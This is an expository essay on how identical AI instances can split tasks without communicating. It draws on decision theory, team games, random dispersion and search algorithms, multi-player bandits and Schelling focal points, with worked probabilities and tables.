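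Identical instances that start together avoid much of this difficulty. The driver's choice affects whether he reaches the second exit, and so where he should think he is, whereas both instances in the XOR game exist whatever they choose. Even if an instance doesn't know which of the two it is, any probability they share has the same success rate either way.

*In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (Taylor, 2016) extends the result about the driver to a wide class of problems in which an agent acts only on what it currently observes. If an agent is following the best policy to choose in advance, causal reasoning gives it no reason to change any single action, provided it weights each situation by how often it expects to be in it. This weighting rule is called the self-indication assumption.

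Some bad policies also pass the same test. A comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT* changes the driver's payoffs to 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for driving past both, so he should obviously never exit. But if he expects always to exit, he reasons that continuing now would mean leaving at the next exit and getting 0, so he exits now and gets 1. "Always exit" therefore passes the causal test, even though it earns half as much as never exiting. Copies can get stuck in the same way if each takes the others' behaviour as given, because following a bad policy can be the sensible response when all the others follow it.

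### Can one instance do better by changing alone?

Emmons and colleagues prove a similar result for teams, whose players all receive the same payoff. Their basic example is the XOR game with 1 added to every score. Two taxis earn 2 if they serve both groups of passengers and 1 if they serve the same group. If each tosses a coin to choose, they earn 1.5 on average.

In the theorem, a strategy is locally optimal if the team can't gain when all the interchangeable players make the same small change. Any such strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing alone, even by a large amount. This is surprising because ruling out gains from small changes usually doesn't rule out gains from large ones.

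The proof is by contradiction. If one player could gain by switching to some action, every interchangeable player could instead switch to it with a tiny probability. Almost always, either nobody switches or exactly one player does, and a single switch is an improvement. Two players might switch at once and do great damage, but the chance of that shrinks with the square of that probability. A small enough probability therefore leaves the team better off overall, so the original strategy can't have been locally optimal.

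The XOR game gives a numerical example. Suppose both instances take A with probability 0.9, so they succeed 18% of the time. One instance could raise this to 90% by always taking B. Now let each instance replace its usual choice with B one time in a hundred:

| What happens | Probability | Success rate in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither replaces its choice | 98.01% | 18% | 17.64% |
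| Exactly one does | 1.98% | 90% | 1.78% |
| Both do | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |

The total is 19.4%, so the small shared change helps, and 0.9 was not locally optimal. Repeating such changes brings both instances to 1/2, where neither can gain by changing alone.

The theorem gives a causal reasoner some reassurance about policies chosen in advance, since no instance has reason to defect from the best one. It also means that once developers have trained one shared network to such an optimum, they can raise the team's score further only by changing at least two agents.

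#### When a shared optimum is unstable

Even when no player can gain by changing strategy alone, several players may gain by changing in different directions. If one taxi chooses home with probability 0.51 and the other with probability 0.49, they serve both groups 50.02% of the time, compared with 50% at even odds. Each taxi then does better by leaning further towards the option it already favours, until one always chooses home, the other never does, and they always serve both groups. Identical instances can't start this process on their own, because one would have to lean towards A and the other towards B.

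Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared strategy is stable under small joint changes of this kind if and only if it is deterministic. They also generated games with random payoffs, two to five players, and two to five actions. The best shared strategy they found was randomized, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. In games with the highest payoffs when everyone takes the same action, it was always deterministic and stable. Instability is therefore associated with tasks that require players to act differently, though random payoffs are only a rough guide to the tasks that developers give AI instances.

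Sometimes the best shared strategy is not to divide the work. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn a reward of 1 if all of them choose action *a*, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* while the rest choose *c*. Any other combination earns nothing. If each robot chooses randomly between *b* and *c*, they get the larger reward at most 39% of the time, so they should all choose *a*.

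#### A difference that several players share

Players can do better even if only some of them can be told apart. Emmons and colleagues place four robot butlers at the corners of a square, each holding either food or drink. A group of guests at each corner can reach the butlers there and at the two adjacent corners. A group scores 2 if it can get both food and drink, 1 if it can get only drink, and 0 without drink. If all four butlers have to follow the same rule, the best rule is to hold food with probability 0.41, and a group scores 1.66 on average.

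If the two pairs of opposite butlers can follow different rules, one pair can hold food and the other drink, and every group then scores 2. The butlers within a pair remain identical, but the task doesn't require them to differ.

### Copies numbered 1 and 2

Even when instances differ in some way they could use, they still have to reason about the difference correctly. In 2010 Dai described a problem in which following his own theory led to a mistake of this kind. Omega, an imaginary being that never lies, tells you that it has copied you and given the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Yours is 1. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If the choices differ, each copy gets $10, and otherwise both get nothing.

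People find this easy because they immediately think of "1 takes A and 2 takes B." The question is whether a general decision method leads to the same answer.

Dai's original theory, now called UDT1, doesn't. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal definition. The agent receives an input *x* and gives every possible output *y* the score

EU(*x*, *y*) = sum over all histories *E* of *M*(*x*, *y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*).

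Here *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values the world history *E*, and *M*(*x*, *y*, *E*) is the probability that *E* occurs if the agent's program returns *y* when it receives *x*. Dai calls *M* the agent's mathematical intuition. The agent returns the output with the highest score.

In the numbered problem, the agent has to judge what its output on input 1 implies about its output on input 2. There are two simple possibilities:

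- If "A on 1" implies "A on 2", then by symmetry "B on 1" implies "B on 2". Both options score $0, which is wrong, because the copies can do better.
- If "A on 1" implies "B on 2", then "B on 1" implies "A on 2". Both options score $10, so the agent might as well return A. The copy with input 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, and both get nothing.

Treating the other copy's choice as a coin toss doesn't help either. Both options then score $5, and the agent is indifferent again.

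Some LessWrong contributors defended UDT1 by pointing out that an agent would succeed if its intuition *M* favoured A on input 1 and B on input 2. Critics replied that this builds the solution into the agent's beliefs without explaining how the agent got them. UDT1 does permit such an agent, but Dai wanted a method that finds the answer.

#### Comparing whole maps

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, has the agent put its number aside for a moment. It first compares complete maps from inputs to outputs, and only then looks up the output for its own number. In McAllister's notation, *M*(*x*, *y*, *E*) becomes *M*(*f*, *E*), the probability of history *E* if the agent's program carries out the whole map *f*. With two numbers and two options, there are four maps:

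| Map | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| 1 to A, 2 to B | A | B | $10 |
| 1 to B, 2 to A | B | A | $10 |

If both copies settle on the third map, their strategy is still symmetric. It also earns the maximum, so no joint change can improve on it, which makes it stable in the sense that Emmons and colleagues use.

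UDT1's failure fits a ranking Dai gave in the comments on *CDT=EDT=UDT*. Causal reasoning can't reliably coordinate even copies that observe the same thing. Evidential reasoning can coordinate such copies, but not copies with different observations. UDT1 can probably coordinate some copies with different observations, but other such copies seem to need UDT1.1.

#### Breaking the tie

Two maps in the table tie for best, so the copies can still conflict. If copy 1 adopts "1 to A, 2 to B" and copy 2 adopts "1 to B, 2 to A", both take A and get nothing. If each copy chooses between the two maps by a private coin toss, they succeed only half the time, the same as they would without numbers.

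Both copies therefore need to break the tie in the same way. Copies that run the same deterministic search do this automatically, for example by taking the first of the best maps, as long as they list the maps in the same order. A coin tossed before the copying also works. It wouldn't help copies without numbers, but here it gives both copies the same map, and their numbers then lead them to different actions.

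Now that the copies have numbers, they need to choose the same map rather than different tasks, so a strong shared preference helps. If each copy independently adopts "1 to A, 2 to B" with probability 0.9 and the reverse map otherwise, they succeed 82% of the time. Without numbers, if each copy chose task A with probability 0.9 and task B otherwise, they would succeed 18% of the time. Language models that reason with private random draws may still choose different maps, so randomness during this step can only hurt a pair that would otherwise have agreed.

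A private coin toss can serve as an imperfect label. If two copies each choose A on heads and B on tails, they succeed whenever their results differ, which is half the time. Unlike a number, a fair coin needs no common tie-breaking rule, because the copies still succeed half the time if one of them chooses B on heads and A on tails.

Ties become a bigger problem with more instances. Three instances and three tasks allow 27 maps, six of which cover all the tasks. Sixteen instances and sixteen tasks allow about 18 quintillion maps, about 21 trillion of which cover all the tasks. No instance could list them all, so it would need a simple rule, such as "take the task with your own number", and reason to expect the other instances to use that rule too.

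#### Is this equilibrium selection?

LessWrong contributors have disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. Some describe it as a way to select among equilibria, treating each instance in each situation as a member of one large team. The best map is then always an equilibrium for the team, but members who adjust only their own actions can get stuck in a worse equilibrium.

Others say that UDT1.1 only corrects how the agent handles its observations. One contributor argued this with two games for Alice and Bob, who are in separate rooms with two buttons each. In one game, they win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and UDT1 reaches the good one because both agents have the same input, so "every instance with this input presses 2" leads to $200 each.

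In the other game, an experimenter tells each agent which button to press, and the instructions may differ. They win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one does, and nothing otherwise. Obeying is the only equilibrium, so the agents don't have to choose among equilibria. Yet a UDT1 agent that relies on proofs can't prove that obeying "press 1" wins $500, because the result also depends on what an agent told to "press 2" does.

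The reply was that UDT1 solves the button-matching game only by assuming that the two choices are correlated. In the experimenter's game, obeying looks better anyway, unless the agent believes that obeying makes the other agent less likely to obey. The dispute is partly about what UDT1 is, because an agent that acts only on what it can prove fails the experimenter's game, while one that acts on probabilities may pass it.

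Both descriptions apply to Dai's problem, but to different steps. Comparing whole maps eliminates "always A" and "always B", neither of which is an equilibrium. Two equally good equilibria remain, so the tie-breaking rule chooses between them. The rule would be unnecessary if the copies got $11 each when copy 1 took A and copy 2 took B, and $10 each for the reverse, because there would then be a single best map. A UDT1 agent that relies on proofs would still fail, because neither A nor B on input 1 guarantees a particular reward until the agent also considers what it does on input 2.

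## How well can instances divide work by independent random choice?

Identical instances that have no numbers and can't communicate have to draw their tasks at random. If there are as many tasks as instances, the chance that a single draw divides the work perfectly falls from 50% for two instances to about one in a million for sixteen. Still, a group of any size covers at least 63% of the tasks on average. If the instances can see where they collided and draw again, ten of them need only about four more rounds until each has its own task.

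### The chance of a perfect split

Suppose *n* instances each independently choose one of *n* tasks at random, with equal probability. There are *n*ⁿ equally likely outcomes, and in *n*! of them every task gets exactly one instance. The chance of a perfect split is therefore *n*!/*n*ⁿ, which is 50% for two instances and about 9% for four.

When *n* instances independently choose among *n* tasks using the same probabilities, a perfect split is most likely if all the tasks are equally likely to be chosen. If the probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of a perfect split is *n*! times their product. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their product is largest when they are all equal.

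Having more options than instances makes it more likely that every instance picks a different one. Suppose *n* instances each pick uniformly at random from *K* options. Because no instance sees the others' picks, we can consider them one at a time. The second avoids the first one's option with probability 1 − 1/*K*, the third avoids both earlier options with probability 1 − 2/*K* if those two differ, and so on. The probability that all of them differ is the product of (1 − *j*/*K*) for *j* from 1 to *n* − 1. Yuan and colleagues prove that no shared distribution can do better.

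| Instances | As many options as instances | 100 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 9% | 94% | 99.4% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 75% | 97% |
| 16 | 0.0001% | 28% | 89% |

Collisions between instances that choose at random follow the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. Any pair of instances can collide, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of instances. A group twice as large therefore needs about four times as many options to keep collisions equally rare. Adding options is easy when instances are naming their output files, but impossible when they are choosing from a fixed list of sixteen bugs.

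### How many tasks the group covers

If *n* instances each choose one of *K* tasks uniformly at random, each instance misses a given task with probability 1 − 1/*K*, and all *n* miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ. The group therefore covers *K*(1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ) tasks on average. For example, sixteen instances choosing among sixteen tasks cover about 10.3 of them. When the number of instances equals the number of tasks, the expected share covered falls towards 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) as both grow.

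Each added instance covers fewer new tasks on average than the one before, so it takes 36 instances to cover 90% of the sixteen tasks on average. Coverage is worse when instances share a preference. If each of sixteen instances takes the first task on the list half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among the rest, they cover only 7.3 tasks on average.

These figures assume that a task gets done if at least one instance takes it. If two instances that edit the same file ruin each other's work, only tasks taken by exactly one instance get done. In the sixteen-task example, about 5.7 tasks get no instance, 6.1 get exactly one and 4.2 get two or more, so the number of tasks completed drops from 10.3 to 6.1.

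When collisions ruin the work and there are more instances than tasks, some instances should do nothing. If sixteen instances each pick one of four tasks uniformly at random, on average only 0.2 tasks get exactly one instance. If each instance instead stays idle with probability 3/4 and otherwise picks at random, the average rises to 1.5.

### Finding a single volunteer

The same calculation applies when exactly one instance should act. Hofstadter's *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) describes such a case, in which an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each may send a telegram to claim a billion dollars, but they can't confer, and the trillionaire pays only if exactly one telegram arrives.

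If all twenty people reason alike and reach a definite answer, either all of them send a telegram or none do. Suppose instead that each of *n* people independently sends a telegram with probability *p*. The probability that a particular person is the only sender is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* people could be that sender, so the probability that exactly one telegram arrives is *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. The slope of this expression has the same sign as 1 − *np*, so the chance of success rises until *p* = 1/*n* and then falls.

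Each of the twenty should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number. They succeed, with exactly one telegram sent, 37.7% of the time. Nobody sends one 35.8% of the time, and two or more people do 26.4% of the time.

At *p* = 1/*n*, the success rate is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. It falls from 50% for two people to 44% for three, but never below 1/*e*, or 36.8%. A large group therefore still produces a single volunteer more than a third of the time, even though it has almost no chance of a perfect split in one draw.

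The instances need a rough estimate of how many of them there are. If the twenty estimate that there are ten and each volunteers with probability 1/10, exactly one volunteers 27% of the time. If they estimate forty and use 1/40, exactly one volunteers 31% of the time.

The best *p* also depends on which failure is worse. If duplicates are harmless, every instance should volunteer. If the job is to send a customer one refund, and each extra refund costs as much as a missing one, twenty instances minimize the average cost by volunteering with probability 3.6% instead of 5%.

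### Tasks of unequal value

Even odds are wrong when some tasks matter more than others. If task *j* is worth *v*ⱼ and each of *n* instances takes it with probability *p*ⱼ, the group covers an average value of

sum over all tasks of *v*ⱼ(1 − (1 − *p*ⱼ)ⁿ).

Suppose two instances must choose between two tasks, worth 3 and 1. If both always take the task worth 3, they earn 3. If each tosses a fair coin, they also earn 3 on average, because they cover both tasks half the time but both choose the task worth 1 a quarter of the time. If each takes the task worth 3 with probability *p*, the average is 1 + 6*p* − 4*p*², which is highest at *p* = 3/4. They then average 3.25, compared with 4 for a perfect split.

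An instance adds to the total only if no other instance takes its task, so taking task *j* adds *v*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹ on average. If this average is higher for one task than for another, the instances can raise the expected total by shifting some probability to the task with the higher average. The best probabilities therefore make the average equal for all tasks the instances might take. In the example, it is 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 for the more valuable task and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 for the other.

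Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, solve this condition for any list of values. The best probability for task *j* is

*p*ⱼ = 1 − *α*/*v*ⱼ^(1/(*n* − 1)),

where *α* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tasks below a certain value get no probability at all. With two instances and tasks worth 4, 3 and 1, each instance should take the first with probability 4/7 and the second with probability 3/7. Either choice adds about 1.7 on average, while the third task can never add more than 1. With three instances the first two tasks are more crowded, and each instance should take the third about 4% of the time.

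If *n* instances choose tasks independently with the best probabilities, the expected total value of the tasks they cover is always more than 63% of what they would get by coordinating perfectly and taking the *n* most valuable tasks. Even choosing among those *n* tasks with equal probability achieves this, because each task is then covered with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is above 63% for every *n*.

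#### Instances that each want their own reward

Collet and Korman's main question is what happens when the choosers are selfish, like animals that each want as much food as possible. The answer depends on what choosers get when they collide. The table applies four rules to the tasks worth 3 and 1, assuming that both instances settle on the same odds and neither gains by changing alone:

| What each gets if both take the same task | Chance that each takes the richer task | Average value covered |
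|---|---|---|
| Its full value | 100% | 3 |
| Half its value | 100% | 3 |
| Nothing | 75% | 3.25 |
| A loss of half its value | 58% | 3.14 |

Selfish instances reach the best coverage when those that choose the same task earn nothing. Collet and Korman prove this for any number of choosers and any list of task values. They also consider the other rules that set the payoff by multiplying a task's value by a factor that depends on how many choose it, and prove that each of these rules gives worse coverage for some list of values.

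This is because, under this rule, an instance's reward matches what it adds to the team's total. It gets the task's value if no other instance chose that task, and nothing otherwise. Splitting the value still rewards an instance for joining a task that another would have done, so both crowd onto the more valuable one. Penalizing an instance for choosing the same task as another takes away reward when the team has lost nothing, so the instances spread out too evenly. Harsher competition therefore helps only up to a point, which Collet and Korman found surprising.

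The result matters to developers who reward or score each instance separately. Rewarding duplicated work, even at a reduced rate, can draw instances to the most valuable tasks. But the theorem is about coverage, where a collision only wastes an instance's effort. If collisions ruin the work, giving no reward for duplicates is no longer guaranteed to be the best rule.

### Searching a list without coordination

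Instances sometimes search a long list for one thing, such as the change that introduced a bug, and can all stop once any of them finds it. Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh study this problem in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination* (2015), using an endless row of boxes in order of priority, one of which holds a treasure. Each searcher opens one box per step. The searchers run the same program, make separate random draws and can't communicate until one finds the treasure.

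A single searcher should open the boxes in order. If *n* searchers were numbered, each could open every *n*th box, and they would find the treasure *n* times as fast. Identical searchers who all open the boxes in order are no faster than one. If they spread out too widely, they may leave an early box unopened for a long time.

The best algorithm balances the two risks:

1. In the first two steps, each searcher opens two random boxes from the first *n* + 1.
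2. In the next two steps, it opens two more from the first 2(*n* + 1), skipping any it has already opened.
3. It continues in this way, adding another *n* + 1 boxes to the range every two steps.

Suppose two searchers each open two boxes at random from the first three, then two more unopened boxes from the first six, then two more from the first nine. After four steps, the chance that a given searcher has missed a particular box is 1/6 for each of the first three and 1/2 for each of the next three. Because they choose independently, the chance that both have missed it is 1/36 for the first group and 1/4 for the second.

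For a treasure far down the list, this method is (*n*/4)(1 + 1/*n*)² times as fast as a single searcher:

| Searchers | Speed-up with numbers | Speed-up without coordination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 25.5 |

A second searcher makes the search only 12.5% faster, and a large group searches at only about a quarter of the speed it would have with perfect coordination. This is a strong reason to give two identical instances different numbers before such a search, so that they can divide the work.

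These figures assume the worst possible hiding place. *Parallel Linear Search with no Coordination for a Randomly Placed Treasure* (Korman and Rodeh, 2016) shows that if the treasure is in a random box of a finite list, large uncoordinated groups take only three times as long as coordinated ones. When searchers know only the relative likelihood of each box holding the treasure, *Parallel Search with no Coordination* (Korman and Rodeh, 2017) gives a method that takes at most 10 steps plus 4(1 + 1/*n*)² times the average time of a coordinated group.

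#### Why no other method is faster

In the proof, let *m* be the probability that one searcher has not opened a particular box after *t* steps. The chance that none of the *n* searchers has opened it is *m*ⁿ, and adding this up over all values of *t* gives the average time until someone opens the box. But a searcher can open at most *t* boxes in *t* steps, so giving one box a higher chance of being opened by then leaves less chance for the others.

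Fraigniaud and colleagues divide the average time to reach each box by its position in the list, then average this ratio over many boxes, giving less weight to later ones. They look for the way to allocate the budget that minimizes this average. The solution has the same form as the best odds for tasks of unequal value, with the boxes' weights in place of the tasks' values. In this solution, the searchers are spread over the first *t*(*n* + 1)/2 boxes after *t* steps, and the algorithm widens its range at the same rate.

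Even with this ideal allocation, the average ratio is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)². However far down the list we start counting, some box has a ratio at least that high, so no algorithm can guarantee a speed-up above (*n* + 1)²/(4*n*), or equivalently (*n*/4)(1 + 1/*n*)².

#### Crashes and mismatched lists

Choosing at random loses speed but lets the group survive failures. If each numbered searcher takes every *n*th box and one crashes, the others never find a treasure in its remaining boxes unless they notice the crash and take over. When searchers draw at random, no box depends on a single searcher. Sixteen searchers can tolerate four crashes by running the algorithm designed for twelve. They are then at least 3.5 times as fast as one searcher even if four crash, compared with 4.5 times for sixteen that never crash.

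Small differences between the searchers' lists can also make a numbered division fail. Suppose searcher 1 opens the odd positions and searcher 2 the even ones, but searcher 2's list has one extra entry near the top. Every later box is then one place further down for searcher 2, so both searchers open the same boxes and neither opens the rest. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that random search keeps the same speed-up as long as the difference between a box's position in each searcher's list and its true position, as a fraction of the true position, shrinks toward zero further down the list.

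If AI instances compile their own lists of files or bugs, one missing entry can shift the number of every later entry. Dividing the list by number is much faster than random search when the instances are reliable and certain to have the same list. Otherwise, random search may be the better choice even though it is slower.

### Drawing again after a collision

Instances do much better if they can see whether their random choices collided and try again. Their choices are then no longer fully independent, because a collision reveals something about what another instance did, even though no instance sends a message. Retrying also requires that a collision do no lasting harm. It works when two instances open the same file, because they can back out, but not when both have already sent the same refund.

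Extra steps to recover from collisions greatly improve the odds of success in the separation test by Yuan and colleagues, where two instances had ten steps to collect eight targets. Two instances choosing at random, with equal probability, among the remaining targets would have a 27% chance of finishing in the minimum four steps, which requires avoiding every collision, and a 98% chance of finishing within ten. The Qwen pairs that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 40.7%, far worse than random choice would have.

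#### Who should redraw

The most important improvement is to let instances keep a task once they have it to themselves. Alpern and Reyniers (2002), in *Spatial Dispersion as a Dynamic Coordination Problem*, compare two rules for *n* agents and *n* locations. Under the first, everyone redraws until the split is perfect. Under the second, an agent that is alone stays where it is, and the others choose evenly among all the locations that don't have exactly one agent. The table gives the average number of further rounds after the first random draw:

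| Agents | Everyone redraws | Only those that collided redraw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 2,755 | 3.8 |

With three agents, the first draw is a perfect split 2/9 of the time. Exactly two agents collide 2/3 of the time. The third agent then stays where it is, and the other two choose between the two remaining locations, as in a repeated XOR game. Each round separates them with probability 1/2, so they need two more rounds on average. All three agents collide 1/9 of the time, and they then need about 2.6 more rounds on average.

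The second rule scales well because, on average, at least 37% of the agents still searching settle in each round, however many there are. When *r* agents choose evenly among *r* locations, each is alone with probability (1 − 1/*r*)ʳ⁻¹, the same expression as for a single volunteer, which never falls below that share.

Alpern and Reyniers prove that this rule is the best possible for two or three agents, as long as those that are alone stay put, but not for larger groups. Suppose five agents land on two locations, three on one and two on the other. All five can see that the groups differ in size, so the three can choose among the empty locations while the two choose between the occupied ones. This takes about 2.4 rounds on average, compared with 3.5 if all five choose from all five locations. The agents can use the difference in group size, which arose by chance, much as they could use labels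 assigned by an operator.

#### How much an instance needs to see

Under the second rule, each agent has to know which locations have exactly one occupant. Grenager, Powers and Shoham (2002), in *Dispersion Games*, compared it with rules that need more or less information. They ran each rule 1,000 times and recorded how the average number of rounds grew with the number of agents:

| Rule | What an agent must see | Growth in rounds |
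|---|---|---|
| Everyone redraws until the split is perfect | Whether the split is perfect | Exponential |
| Predict the others from their past choices and respond | Everyone's choices | Exponential |
| Stay once alone, otherwise redraw from all tasks | How many chose its own task | Linear |
| Stay once alone, otherwise redraw from tasks without exactly one taker | How many chose each task | Logarithmic |

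Prediction needs the most information but is still as slow, in this sense, as blind redrawing. The agents tend to switch together, like the causal reasoners in the XOR game. Grenager and colleagues had to add small random errors to the agents' estimates to stop this.

The gap between linear and logarithmic growth comes mostly from the last few agents. Suppose fifteen of sixteen agents have settled on tasks and the last one can't see which task is free. It finds the free task with probability 1/16 in each round, so it needs sixteen rounds on average. If it could see which tasks were taken, it would need one round.

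Grenager and colleagues also extended the logarithmic rule to unequal numbers of agents and tasks. An agent on an overcrowded task stays with a probability set to shrink the crowd to the average size, and otherwise moves to a less crowded task. Hao, Song and colleagues checked both versions in *Probabilistic Model Checking Multi-agent Behaviors in Dispersion Games Using Counter Abstraction*, using software that examines every possible sequence of states. They confirmed that the original rule always ends in a perfect split, but found that the extended one may not settle.

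This can happen with five agents and three tasks. The most even split is two, two and one, but the average is 5/3, so a task with two agents counts as slightly overcrowded. Each agent on such a task stays with probability 5/6 and otherwise moves to the task with one agent. If only one agent moves, the split is still two, two and one. But about 13% of the time, two or more of the four move, which makes the split less even. Instances that outnumber their tasks therefore also need a rule for when to stop moving.

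#### Musical Chairs

Instances may also have to learn which tasks are worth taking and how many other instances there are. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, study this with radios that share a set of channels of unknown quality. In each round, every radio picks a channel. It receives a random reward that depends on the channel's quality, or nothing if another radio picked the same one. There are more channels than radios, and the radios can't communicate. Their algorithm, Musical Chairs, has three phases:

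1. Each radio picks channels evenly at random for a fixed number of rounds, recording its rewards and collisions.
2. It ranks the channels by average reward and estimates the number of radios, *N*, from how often it collided.
3. It picks at random from the best *N* channels until it has one to itself, and then stays there for good.

The estimate works because a radio that picks evenly among *K* channels avoids the *N* − 1 others with probability (1 − 1/*K*)^(*N* − 1). If there are ten channels and a radio is alone in 66% of rounds, there must be five radios, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66.

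Rosenski and colleagues measure the reward that the radios lose compared with occupying the best *N* channels from the start. If the radios rank the channels and count themselves correctly in the first two phases, they lose at most 2*e*²*N*² on average in the third, or about 370 for five radios. Once they have all settled, they lose nothing more.

The first phase takes the most rounds. With ten channels, the proof requires about 18,000 rounds for a 95% chance of counting the radios correctly. A radio can get through that many quickly, but an AI instance that spends minutes on each task can't. Developers can avoid most of these rounds by telling each instance how many instances there are and which tasks matter, which leaves only the third phase.

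Radios that join or leave cause a further problem. When one leaves, the others don't search for the channel it freed. Rosenski and colleagues therefore have all the radios restart the algorithm at regular intervals, which requires a shared clock.

A radio may also be unable to distinguish a collision from an unlucky round with no reward. But a positive reward proves that it was alone, so it can keep choosing channels at random until it gets one, then stay on that channel. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) proves that a radio's chance of remaining unsettled shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. A radio that finishes learning early must keep choosing at random until the others finish too, because settling on one channel would change how often they collide there and distort their estimates.

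According to *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022), the earliest algorithms for this problem assumed that the players had agreed in advance on who was assigned which number, and each number corresponded to a different place in the ranking. Musical Chairs can produce such numbers. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information* (2021) uses a version of it early on to give every player a different rank, and the players then move through the channels in sequence without colliding. AI instances could similarly settle on different entries in a numbered list and keep those numbers as identifiers, so they need to go through the collisions only once.

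## Do focal points help instances separate, or only meet?

Random choice ignores the tasks' names and their places on the list, details that people often rely on when they can't talk to each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City without having agreed on a place. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. Schelling's work gave us the term "focal point" for an option that stands out, so that people choosing separately expect one another to pick it.

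Focal points help people meet, but they can lead copies of an AI model to the same choice when the copies need to split up, because an option that stands out to one copy stands out to all of them. An obvious rule for assigning tasks, such as "the first instance takes the first task", can help them separate, but only if each instance knows its place in the order.

### Why people pick the same option

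Standard game theory doesn't explain Schelling's result. Meeting at Grand Central is a Nash equilibrium, since neither person gains by going elsewhere alone, but so is meeting at any other spot in the city.

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained such choices through expectations. Each person wants to go where the other will go and knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Anything that makes one option conspicuous to both can therefore lead them both to choose it. Precedent often has this effect. If they met at the station last time, each expects the other to go there again. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to follow it and prefer to follow it if others do.

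Precedent alone doesn't determine what to do next, because any history fits many patterns. Two people who met at the station on two Mondays might conclude that they always meet there, or that they meet there only on Mondays. Sugden argues in *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* that people extend whichever pattern stands out to them. In other work, Sugden suggests that people in these situations ask "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do?" and carry out their own part of the answer. This is close to choosing a policy in advance for all the copies.

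Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory starts from what each player notices. Suppose two people must choose the same block from ten, and one block has a faint scratch. Someone who misses the scratch can only pick at random, and matches 10% of the time. A player who notices it can choose the scratched block, which succeeds 55% of the time if the partner has an even chance of noticing the scratch and doing the same. Copies of a model with the same inputs are equally likely to notice any given feature, which makes them good at this game.

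People also adjust their answers when they are trying to match. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) asked one group to pick any answers to a list of questions and another to try to match an unknown partner's answers. For a day of the year, 6% of the first group and 44% of the second chose 25 December. For a number, the first group's most common choice was 7, at 11%, while 40% of the second group chose 1. People trying to match look for an answer their partner would also find obvious, rather than just giving the first one that comes to mind.

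### A standout option makes copies collide

Suppose two identical instances choose independently among ten tasks, one of which stands out. If each takes that task with probability *s* and otherwise chooses evenly among the other nine, they match with probability *s*² + (1 − *s*)²/9:

| Chance that each instance takes the standout task | Instances choose the same task | Instances choose different tasks |
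|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 28% | 72% |
| 90% | 81% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The more strongly the standout task attracts each instance, the more often the two meet. Deliberately avoiding it is also slightly worse than treating it like any other, because both instances then crowd into the other nine tasks. Identical instances that want to separate therefore gain nothing from having one option stand out. Lottery players similarly tend to bet on the same numbers, even though winners have to share the prize.

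A cleverer instance might try to exploit the standout option by predicting what its copy will do. Level-*k* theory models how people reason this way in games. Level-0 players follow some unreflective tendency, level-1 players respond to level 0, level-2 players respond to level 1, and so on. In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) work out what this implies when two players see the same row of boxes with one odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike".

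If the players want to match, everyone above level 0 chooses "love". If they want to differ, level-1 players avoid "love" because they expect others to choose it. Level-2 players expect others to avoid it, so they choose it, and level-3 players expect that and avoid it.

Two people may choose different boxes because they reason to different depths, but copies tend to reason to the same depth. With four boxes, two level-1 copies both choose among the three boxes other than "love" and succeed 67% of the time. Two level-2 copies both choose "love" and always collide. Copies that ignore the words and choose at random do better than either pair, succeeding 75% of the time.

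Level-*k* theory may not describe people well. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had 80 people play matching and differing games with such boxes, and another 200 play hide-and-seek. They found little support for the idea that people start from the same unreflective tendency in all these games. Crawford, in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, disputes their interpretation. Whichever side is right, copies still have a problem whenever both take the same number of steps of reasoning.

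### A standout assignment needs to say who is who

Lewis gives an example in which a convention does make people act differently from each other. When a phone call cuts out, one person should call back and the other should wait. If both call, they get a busy signal, and if neither does, the conversation is over. This is the XOR game. In Lewis's home town, the convention was that the original caller calls back.

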